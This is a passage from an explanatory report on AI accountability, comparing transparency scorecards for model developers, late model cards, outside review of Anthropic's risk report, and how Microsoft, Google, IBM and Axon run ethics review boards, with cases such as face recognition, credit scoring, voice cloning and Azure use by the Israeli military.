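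IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66. Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39) and OpenAI (35) were in the middle, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Microsoft declined to take part.

Twelve of the 13 companies released results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only four released results from tests of risk when the model came out. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know to judge whether a model worked out its answers or memorized them. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues point out that many of these companies publish a model card or technical report, so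 a published card may still omit these basic facts.

The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, largely because the set of companies changed. The four companies that the Index scored for the first time in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The published scores imply that the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points, from roughly 55 to 49, so the change in companies accounts for around two-thirds of the 17-point drop.

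The remaining six points reflect both real changes and changes to the test. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues do not work out how much of the fall these changes explain, which would be hard with so few constant indicators.

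The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that writes its own report can disclose facts that outsiders would not find. French developer Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points.

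Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's score fell by 29 points, partly because it published no technical report for Llama 4. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16 under the stricter rules, so the gap between open and secretive companies seems to have widened.

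The Index does not measure fairness, and little else does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time do not exist.

### Why two checklists disagree about xAI

Mamirov and colleagues published a rival score, the AI Transparency Atlas, in December 2025, the same month as the Index. It rates xAI very differently from the Index, placing it among the most complete providers at about 80%, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft. Most providers score below 60%. The table shows how the two checklists divide their points.

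| | Transparency Index | AI Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Company reports and public documents | Public documents only |
| Scorers | Two researchers | Three language models, by majority vote |
| Training data | 20 points | 15 points |
| Hardware, computing and energy | 9 points | 3 points |
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards in the model | 10 points | 49 points |
| Actual use, impact and monitoring after release | 19 points | None |
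| Result for xAI | 14 | About 80 |

Under the Atlas's weights, a developer could score 80% while disclosing nothing about its training data, hardware, software or energy use, if it covered everything else in detail. On the Index, a developer would lose 29 points for omitting the same information about data and computing, and it is also scored on whether it publishes figures on who uses the model and for what. xAI earned no points on the Index for training data, and 12 of its 14 points came from its release practices, its rules on use and behaviour, and its advice on safeguards for customers.

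The weights explain only part of the gap, because the Index also gave xAI no points for disclosing risks or the model's own safeguards, the subjects the Atlas rewards most. One likely reason is that the two teams looked at different models. The Index scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrate on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. xAI may have published more about safety by then.

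The two teams also set different standards of proof. To earn all five points for risks on the Index, a company has to name its outside evaluators and publish the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its tests. For the Atlas, a search tool gathers documents and three language models rate the information on each topic as detailed, superficial or absent. This process costs less than $3 for 50 models, so anyone can repeat it often, but its ratings may be too generous. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for gathering evidence, it often found useful documents they had missed, but also some that only looked relevant, so an expert had to check what it found.

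Both scores can therefore be right, and they suggest that xAI had begun to publish a fair amount about the safety of its newer model while disclosing very little about how it builds its models or who uses them. The Atlas would be more useful to a school worried about dangerous answers, and the Index to a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books. Neither score measures how safe a model is, since a developer could earn full marks by reporting very poor safety results in detail.

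### A model that came out before its card

A complete card is of little use to early customers if it arrives late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported for Fortune that the card was still missing on 9 April. Google DeepMind told them that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether UK or US government safety institutes had also tested the model.

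At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report with every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing ones. These reports were to cover safety tests, significant limitations and effects on fairness and bias. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All of these commitments were voluntary. Nolan and Kahn describe the delay as an apparent violation of them.

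Other companies were slow too. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Google's statement may well be accurate, and the company may have had full test results on the day of release. But the public could not check, and anyone who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro in those first two weeks did so without a card. Google also did not treat publishing the card as a condition for releasing the model.

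### Checking what a company writes about itself

Checklists such as the Index measure whether a company has disclosed something, but mostly don't verify what it disclosed. Mitchell and colleagues had warned that a card is only as honest as its author. Outsiders can seldom check, because they lack the company's internal records, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, got the chance in 2026. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and it gave METR a fuller, private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own AI research.

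*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, the company reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2"; its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

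Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it understated the acceleration, because an ordinary reader would assume a figure well below 2 and would not learn that the company considered a higher one plausible. The difference also affected the conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

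The public can't retrace all of this reasoning. METR's evaluators disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The agreement did let the evaluators disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether their findings depended on the removed evidence.

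An earlier review of another part of the risk report had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a company that can veto a review has a good deal of control over which criticisms the public reads. Most model cards get no outside review, though it is clearly better than relying on the company's account alone. The comparison of the two versions of the August report is a good example of what such a review can catch.

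### Do cards change decisions?

A card could lead a buyer to reject a model, a user to avoid an unsuitable task, or an engineer to repair a fault before release. The experiment by Liang and colleagues is the only study described here that measured the behaviour of possible readers, and its two batches gave conflicting results. The 100 most downloaded models had cards averaging 521 words, against 191 for all cards, but this is also weak evidence that cards affect decisions, because developers of popular models may simply have more staff to write them.

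Some indirect evidence suggests that business customers care about disclosure. On the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants assurances about data and testing. IBM does advertise its models as trustworthy. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. The evidence also concerns disclosure in general rather than model cards, and a customer might get the same assurances from a contract or a sales meeting without opening a card.

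There is better evidence that developers respond to being graded. After seeing their first scores for 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by about ten points. Some of the information was new to the public. By the end, eight of the 13 companies had disclosed how they protect their models from theft, partly in response to the Index. Public scoring can improve documents, but Wan and colleagues did not test whether it led any company to change a model.

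The toxicity scorer remains the best case for engineers, but its makers reduced its bias without the help of a card. None of the studies above followed a team that delayed or repaired a model because it had to fill in a card. Such cases may exist but be hard to see, because a team that finds a fault while preparing a card can fix it before anyone outside knows. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may treat cards mainly as marketing.

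None of these studies followed a purchase either, so they offer no evidence that a buyer has turned down a model because of its card. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking people who buy software for hospitals or banks to choose between two models, and showing only half of them a card disclosing that the cheaper model works badly for some of their patients or customers. If both groups chose the cheaper model equally often, fuller cards alone would be unlikely to protect those patients and customers.

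## How does a company review a new use of AI?

A model card leaves users to decide whether a model suits their purpose, and many of them may never read the card. Before it releases a product or signs a contract, a company can also decide whether its AI should be used for a particular purpose. Its reviewers can approve a proposal as it stands, narrow it to a safer use, attach conditions or refuse it.

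Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme is the easiest review process to follow from start to finish, because the company has published its criteria, a worked case and some figures.

### What triggers a review

Reporting is mandatory under the rules in Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from 2023. Employees who develop or deploy an AI system must report it if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

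- Have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. One example is a system that decides which patients get priority for healthcare.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury. A safety alarm in a factory could do this by failing.
- Restrict or undermine someone's human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces could limit the right to assemble.

Many products that look harmless need a review because people could misuse them. For example, software that recreates a lost voice helps a patient who can no longer speak, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate somebody.

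The first trigger is broader than the version Microsoft teaches to other organisations, and perhaps broader than it once was. In Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, the equivalent trigger covers AI that might directly lead to the denial of services such as housing, insurance or healthcare. A hospital system that moves a patient down the waiting list could meet the current test even though it doesn't deny anyone treatment.

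Some proposals never reach the reviewers because Microsoft has already ruled on the whole category. Its Office of Responsible AI, which runs the programme, keeps a periodically updated list of restricted uses, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use, and sensitive uses of such applications go to review. Product teams also list "unsupported uses", for which they did not design or test the system. These resemble the out-of-scope uses on a model card.

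The intake stage relies on employees to recognise and report sensitive projects, so it can miss some. Training and a central reporting tool should reduce these misses, but Microsoft's accounts of the programme include no estimate of how many there are.

### One police request, three uses

Microsoft's training module follows a real case in which a law enforcement agency wanted a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses through the reporting tool.

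The submission went to a Responsible AI Champion, an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules and links them to the central office. The Champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer. At this stage, a Champion also looks for earlier decisions on similar cases and can apply existing guidance if it fits. This case needed more expertise, so it went to a working group of the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics. The hardest cases can go on to the full committee and then to senior leaders, who decide cases that are both new and high-impact.

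The working group judged each use separately. It called face recognition at traffic stops premature and would not support it, because neither the technology nor its safeguards could prevent serious harm when the system made a mistake. Microsoft notes that the higher error rates for women and minorities could lead to more wrongful arrests in these groups.

Wanted drivers are rare, so even an accurate system could flag mostly innocent people. Similarly, when harmful messages are rare, most of the messages a filter blocks can be harmless. A prison presumably has better lighting, a fixed list of inmates and more time to check a doubtful match.

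One use in the request was refused, but the working group allowed Microsoft to develop a trial version for the two prison uses, with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, the customer had to train its staff and exchange feedback with Microsoft, and any wider deployment would need another discussion.

According to the training module, Microsoft explained its concerns about traffic stops, and the customer decided not to pursue that use. *Governing AI* contains a very similar story, in which Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. The two accounts may describe the same customer. If they do, the same outcome could count as a refusal by Microsoft or a withdrawal by the customer, which would make refusals harder to count.

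### Who asks the questions, and what they ask

Microsoft's current process relies on a permanent Sensitive Uses team inside its Office of Responsible AI. Its members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science and international relations. For particularly novel or high-impact cases, they consult a Sensitive Uses Panel of colleagues with expertise in areas such as human rights, research and customer relations. The reviewers are all Microsoft employees, which raises the question of how independent they are, part of the wider question of how much power such boards have.

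The team starts from an impact assessment by the product's developers. The assessment describes what the system is for, how it will solve the problem and whom it will affect, including people other than the customer. The reviewers then question the developers and issue requirements for the project, in addition to those that Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard imposes on every product.

Smart Impression, for example, had to meet such requirements. It drafts the "impression", the summary of important findings that ends a radiologist's report. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that reviewers worried that drafts might not match the findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the developers left the tool off by default and kept each draft out of the patient's record until a radiologist had reviewed and signed it. By the end of a public trial, radiologists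 were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. The remaining drafts, more than a quarter, needed larger changes or went unused, which is a strong argument for requiring a radiologist to sign off.

Copilot Health answers questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices. Its review considered the problem of users leaving out relevant details. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could make the pain a sign of something serious. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate it. The company first released it only to selected adults in the United States, because its user research had covered people like them.

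Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, because it can act on a user's behalf. It now asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. These limits are sensible, but Microsoft does not say which ones the reviewers required and which the developers would have added anyway. The same is true of the safeguards in Copilot Health.

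### How many cases, and how many refusals?

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. That is about 38 a month, up from about 14 a month between July 2022 and May 2023. The rise could reflect more AI products, better reporting or both.

More than 30% of the latest year's cases concerned agents, tools that operate a computer for the user, or other forms of autonomy in office work. None of the three published triggers mentions autonomy, so Microsoft seems to treat it as a sign that one of the listed harms is more likely. Nearly 30% of the cases were systems built for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21% (roughly 28 cases) were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (roughly 14 cases) were for financial services.

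In its account of the programme, Microsoft does not disclose how many cases it refused, narrowed, approved with conditions or approved unchanged. Without those counts, the number of submissions measures only how much work the reviewers receive. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a low one could mean that the reviewers are lenient or that staff have learned which proposals to drop before submitting them.

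Microsoft also runs a much larger review process for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through it in the same year, about ten every working day, which is too many for a panel to debate each one at length. Instead, employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to estimate the risk and send them the relevant requirements.

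This is a reasonable way to handle a large volume of reviews. An engineer can more reliably say whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations than judge whether it is dangerous. A wrong answer could still send a risky product into an easier review. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, but it gives no figures for the errors they find. The two streams probably overlap, since Copilot Cowork is a generative AI product that also needed a Sensitive Uses review, so adding their totals would probably count some products twice.

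### Google's committees, then and now

In 2020 and 2021, Google Cloud had separate committees to review potential customer deals and products. The deals committee, known internally as Lemonaid, had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. The product committee was called Iced Tea. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, ranked above both and ruled on questions for the whole company. The companies' ethics chiefs described their committees to Reuters in 2021, in an article that Claims Journal carried.

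Reviewing products separately from deals saved work. Google Cloud had already reviewed each standard product and written a plan for keeping it within the company's principles, so the deal committee could concentrate on unusual requests. The product committee went through the principles one by one in live meetings. According to Frey, who sat on both Cloud committees, their members ranged from people early in their careers to senior executives, and several had studied philosophy, ethics or social science.

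Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, sets out four steps:

1. Intake: a team asks for advice, or reviewers pick a case from the flow of new papers, products and projects.
2. Analysis: reviewers weigh the possible benefits and harms, consult specialists in areas such as privacy, and apply precedents.
3. Adjustment: reviewers recommend tests and changes, and sometimes consult outside experts.
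4. Decision: reviewers approve or reject the application, but a council of senior executives decides if several products might be affected.

The decision can then become a precedent for later cases. Google compares this to case law, the past judgments that courts follow. Precedents save reviewers from starting afresh each time and should lead them to treat similar cases alike. The comparison is imperfect because courts normally publish their judgments, whereas Google does not disclose every decision. Frey defends this on grounds of privacy, but it means that a customer whose project Google has refused may be unable to argue that Google approved a similar one.

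Google now organises its reviews around launches. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models. Applications built on those models go through central risk reviews by experts and several forums of their own, according to Google's February 2026 progress report. A separate AGI Futures Council advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, but does not approve individual launches. Its members include senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

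Google's description of these forums does not mention a committee for customer deals. Deal reviews may continue under another name, but an outsider can't tell whether a lender's request for a custom credit-scoring system would get a review like Lemonaid's today.

### IBM's board and its focal points

IBM relies more on trained representatives in its business units, called "focal points". Colleagues first bring new projects to these representatives, who refer difficult cases to the central AI Ethics Board. In 2021, the board had about 20 members, all department heads. A committee of senior leaders oversees it and helps decide how much risk the company will accept. IBM also has a volunteer-style network of employees who promote its ethical principles in their own teams, and a project office that helps set the board's agenda.

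IBM's reviewers ask who will use the system, whether it violates anyone's rights, whether it handles data lawfully and whether it meets the company's principles. IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* adds that they can consult earlier cases and a list of uses that always need the board's approval. The list limits a focal point's discretion where a mistake would matter most. In other cases, IBM's review process depends on the focal point recognising a hard question, much as Microsoft's depends on employees reporting one.

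The board is now called the Responsible Technology Board, and IBM gives it responsibility for other emerging technologies as well as AI. By 2021 it had already begun discussing implants and wearable devices that connect brains to computers. The board works within the Integrated Governance Program, which IBM created by expanding its existing privacy programme (IBM, 2024).

### Credit scores at Google

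The four decisions that the ethics chiefs described to Reuters show what these committees argued about. In September 2020, a financial company asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to. Google expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a place in it. After weeks of discussion, the Lemonaid committee voted unanimously in October to reject the project.

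The committee's reason was that the system would have to learn from past lending and could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Better mathematics alone would not solve this, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Employers have the same problem with applicants they don't shortlist.

Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company. After rejecting this fourth one, it adopted a policy of declining every deal related to creditworthiness until it could resolve these concerns. The policy works much like an entry on the kind of checklist that Frey had called impossible a month earlier. It spared the sales staff from pursuing deals that the committee would probably reject.

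A blanket rule excludes good projects along with bad ones. A lender might, for example, want AI to find creditworthy applicants whom its existing rules wrongly reject. Google seems to have accepted this temporarily. It told its sales staff that it still hoped to develop credit-related applications once research on unfair bias had caught up, but it set no date. The client could still ask another supplier, so the refusal kept Google out of the project but did not necessarily protect any borrowers.

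### Thirteen emotions

Since 2015, Google had offered a Cloud service that sorted photographs of people into four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. It planned to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, but Iced Tea blocked them all.

The decision followed a 2020 ruling by the Advanced Technology Review Council that held back new services for reading emotions. The council ruled this way mainly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so a label could be insensitive as well as wrong. The smile detector's developers had ruled out emotion detection for a related reason.

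Google was considering a replacement that would describe movements such as frowning and smiling without interpreting them. This would make the service easier to test, because two people looking at a photograph can usually agree on whether a woman is frowning, even if they can't tell whether she is sad, annoyed or facing the sun.

The four older labels were harder to deal with. Iced Tea placed them under review in 2021, and Google said it might soon withdraw the service, but it had not done so when Reuters reported the decision. The company therefore blocked the label for embarrassment but still offered the one for sorrow, although the cultural objection applies to both. One likely reason is that customers already relied on the older labels but not on the unreleased ones. This supports Frey's advice to hold reviews early in a product's development.

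### Two years on a synthetic voice

Microsoft's reviewers spent far longer reviewing software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could help people who were losing their speech, and companies wanted it for customer service and audiobooks. It could also be used to fake recordings of politicians. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, the company's president, before approving a full release in February 2021 under the name Custom Neural Voice.

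As conditions of the approval, customers had to apply for access and state their purpose, and staff trained in Microsoft's AI policy had to approve each purchase. Customers also needed consent from the person whose voice they wanted to copy. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* describes a check that compares a recording of the speaker's acknowledgement with the audio used to build the voice, which should stop a customer from pairing one person's consent with another person's speech. Wright (2021) reported that the code of conduct also banned imitating politicians and government officials, even with their consent.

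That last rule was needed because the consent check mainly protects the speaker. The ban protects voters, whom a synthetic voice could deceive even if the politician had agreed to it.

Microsoft (2022) announced that it would draw on its experience with Custom Neural Voice and apply similar controls to its face recognition services. A long debate over one product can therefore save time on the next if the two raise similar problems. Limits on access and advance approval of uses transfer easily from voices to faces, but consent transfers less well. A speaker can record a statement before a company copies her voice, while a passer-by may not know that a camera is there.

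Microsoft has since made copying a voice much easier. Its newer model, MAI-Voice-2, needs only a few seconds of audio and no further training, according to *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*. The *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* keeps the main safeguards, telling customers to apply for access and then upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker. The recording may be a weaker safeguard than it was in 2021, since a fraudster could try to fake it with another company's voice software. That makes the approval of each customer more important.

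### Fever cameras and a later contract

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board declined. It concluded that people could do the checks by hand and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database.

The board compared the proposed use of face recognition with a simpler way of doing the same job and found that the AI would reduce privacy without enough benefit in return. Many reviews could use this test without having to decide whether a technology is good or bad in itself.

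IBM soon went further. In June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress in a letter that the company would stop offering "general purpose" face recognition. This must have been less than six months after the fever decision, although Reuters gave the gap as six months, because the pandemic had not begun six months before the letter.

Three years later, IBM signed a contract with the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing, Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* put the contract's value at £54.7 million and said it was for matching biometric data for immigration controls, passports, visas and police investigations. IBM would take over a matching system that Fujitsu had built and add new search functions.

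IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment, according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's 70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, objected because of the risks to people's rights in immigration enforcement. Other critics focused on one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a whole database to identify someone. This is more intrusive than one-to-one matching, which only checks whether a traveller is the person shown in their passport.

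The dispute depends largely on the words "general purpose". IBM can argue that a system for one ministry, with a defined set of tasks, is not general. Its critics can reply that the tasks include searching for people on behalf of the police and immigration officers, which is close to what the 2020 letter seemed to rule out. Under the narrower reading, IBM could sell face recognition to almost any customer with a specific use in mind.

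## How much power do review boards have?

IBM's board could turn down the fever cameras, but the later dispute over the Home Office contract depended on the meaning of "general purpose", a phrase that IBM had chosen itself. A company that sets up a review board also writes the rules the board works under. Five questions help to establish how much power those rules give it:

- Can the board stop a project, or only advise against it?
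- Who chooses its members, and who can remove them?
- What information do the members see?
- Does anyone outside the company learn what they decided?
- Who can change the principles they apply?

A board can do well on four of these and still achieve little because of the fifth.

### Employees, contracts and shares

The committees at Microsoft, Google and IBM consist of employees, who know how their company works and can often learn more from a chat with a colleague than an outsider could from a formal request. But senior managers can overrule or dissolve a committee, or move its members to other jobs. Members also have to keep working with the colleagues whose projects they reject.

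Two departures from Google made this risk widely known. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI research team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the model card proposal, and accused her of breaking its rules on confidential files. Both did research rather than approve products, but reviewers elsewhere in the company almost certainly heard the news.

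A company can instead appoint outsiders, but it can ignore them if they only advise. To bind itself, it can sign a contract, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder to cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. Even so, if a company broke such a contract, a court would usually order it to pay compensation and would be unlikely to make it follow the ruling.

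Company law can give an oversight body stronger power over a company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust does not review products, so its influence on any one launch is indirect.

| Arrangement | Example | What the company can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of employees | IBM's Responsible Technology Board | Overrule, reorganise or dissolve it |
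| Outside advisers | The former ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers | Ignore the advice, though members may resign in public |
| Outside body with a contract | Meta's Oversight Board | Break the contract and probably pay compensation |
| Trust with special shares | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Little, as long as the trust keeps its voting power |

A board's power also depends on its voting rules. Suppose a board has 12 members and needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, to act. Five members can then ensure that a launch goes ahead if the board must vote to stop it, or prevent the launch if the board must vote to approve it.

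### Two outside boards that collapsed

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider the ethics of AI and other new technologies. The members included Kay Coles James, president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company. Google employees petitioned for their removal, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

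Google had chosen the council's members and could end the council at any time. The employees who signed the petitions had no formal role, but they influenced the company more than the council did.

Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board lasted three years. It held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones that could be stationed in schools. It had not consulted the board about using them in schools, and most members had recently advised against even a small trial with the police. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

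The resignations probably had more effect than the advice. Outside members can threaten to resign more easily than employees can, because leaving Axon's board meant giving up about $15,000 a year rather than a career. But they can resign only once, and after the nine members left, Axon no longer had a working board to consult about its next product.

### Who can change the principles

Google's reviewers could once cite the four prohibitions in its original AI principles, but the company removed that list in February 2025. The new version commits the company to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the announcement, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, pointed to global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

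Google's removal of its list of prohibitions makes a reviewer's job harder. Under the old list, a reviewer who objected to a weapons contract could point to a sentence that ruled it out, and anyone who wanted the contract had to explain why it was an exception. Now the reviewer has to argue that the contract would do more harm than good. Google's reviewers may still reject such work, and the removal does not show that they have approved any. The company could drop the prohibitions because they were its own voluntary policy, and customers or employees who had relied on them had no say.

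### What Microsoft could not see

Reviewers may have clear principles and the authority to enforce them but lack the facts. In early 2025, Microsoft's employees and the press raised concerns that the Israeli military was using the company's Azure cloud service and AI to target people in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the concerns internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. That May, after interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

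On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises the allegations. The system had reportedly run since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

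Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The company had therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

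Microsoft could not access the customer's files because it promises not to look at them in this type of investigation. The investigators worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The second review probably succeeded where the first had failed because The Guardian had told the investigators where to look.

The promise of privacy is usually a good one. A hospital would not want Microsoft to read its patients' records to check that the hospital was using Azure ethically. But the promise makes a ban on mass surveillance hard to enforce, because the company has to rely on what the customer says, what its own staff notice, and indirect signs such as the amount of storage used. Leaked documents reportedly referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, although it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit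 8200.

In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which announces five changes. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before signing contracts related to national security, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also reported. It will periodically review how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes, and it will reassess how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. Employees will get more guidance on acceptable uses, and they can already report concerns anonymously through a new channel called Trusted Technology Review.

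Checks before a contract help only if someone involved describes the real use, which may not have happened here. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, and the June summary does not mention it. The later reviews and the reporting channel seem more likely to catch a similar case, since a customer's use of cloud storage can change long after the contract is signed.

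The digital rights group EFF and four other organisations wrote to Microsoft in May 2026 asking it to publish the findings of its investigation. After the summary came out, Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the summary did not explain the investigation's methods or specific findings, set no deadlines and offered no remedy to the people harmed. The first complaint is a little too strong, because the summary describes the kind of records the investigators used. But it omits how much data the ministry stored and for how long.

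The investors also argue that Microsoft may have discouraged employees from reporting problems by firing four workers who had joined protests over Gaza in 2025. Their proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights checks work won more than 26% of the vote in 2025, and shareholders are due to vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

Microsoft's statements on the case do not mention the Sensitive Uses programme, possibly because renting out storage does not look like an AI project and nobody thought to submit it. A board that reviews only AI can miss the ordinary services that make a harmful use of AI possible.

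Cutting off the service may not have ended the surveillance either. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and the lender that Google Cloud turned away could likewise try another supplier.

### What people who do this work report

Cases that reach the newspapers are unusual. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) covers ordinary ones, drawing on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Three of the four researchers were at Stanford University and one was at Google Research.

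The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly but had little authority over them. They generally could not require changes before a product launch, so they had to persuade people. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

Late consultation made persuasion harder. Interviewees described good experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came to them after training a model, when any serious change would cause a delay.

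Company targets also made their work harder. Product teams had to meet goals for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of an ethical change were hard to measure. An intern at one large company had to look for proof that leaving out a safeguard would lose the company more money than adding one, and he never saw such proof. His team had three bosses in three months, so he struggled to find out what others had already tried. Another interviewee left his job because he feared having to become a whistleblower, without protection, if something went wrong.

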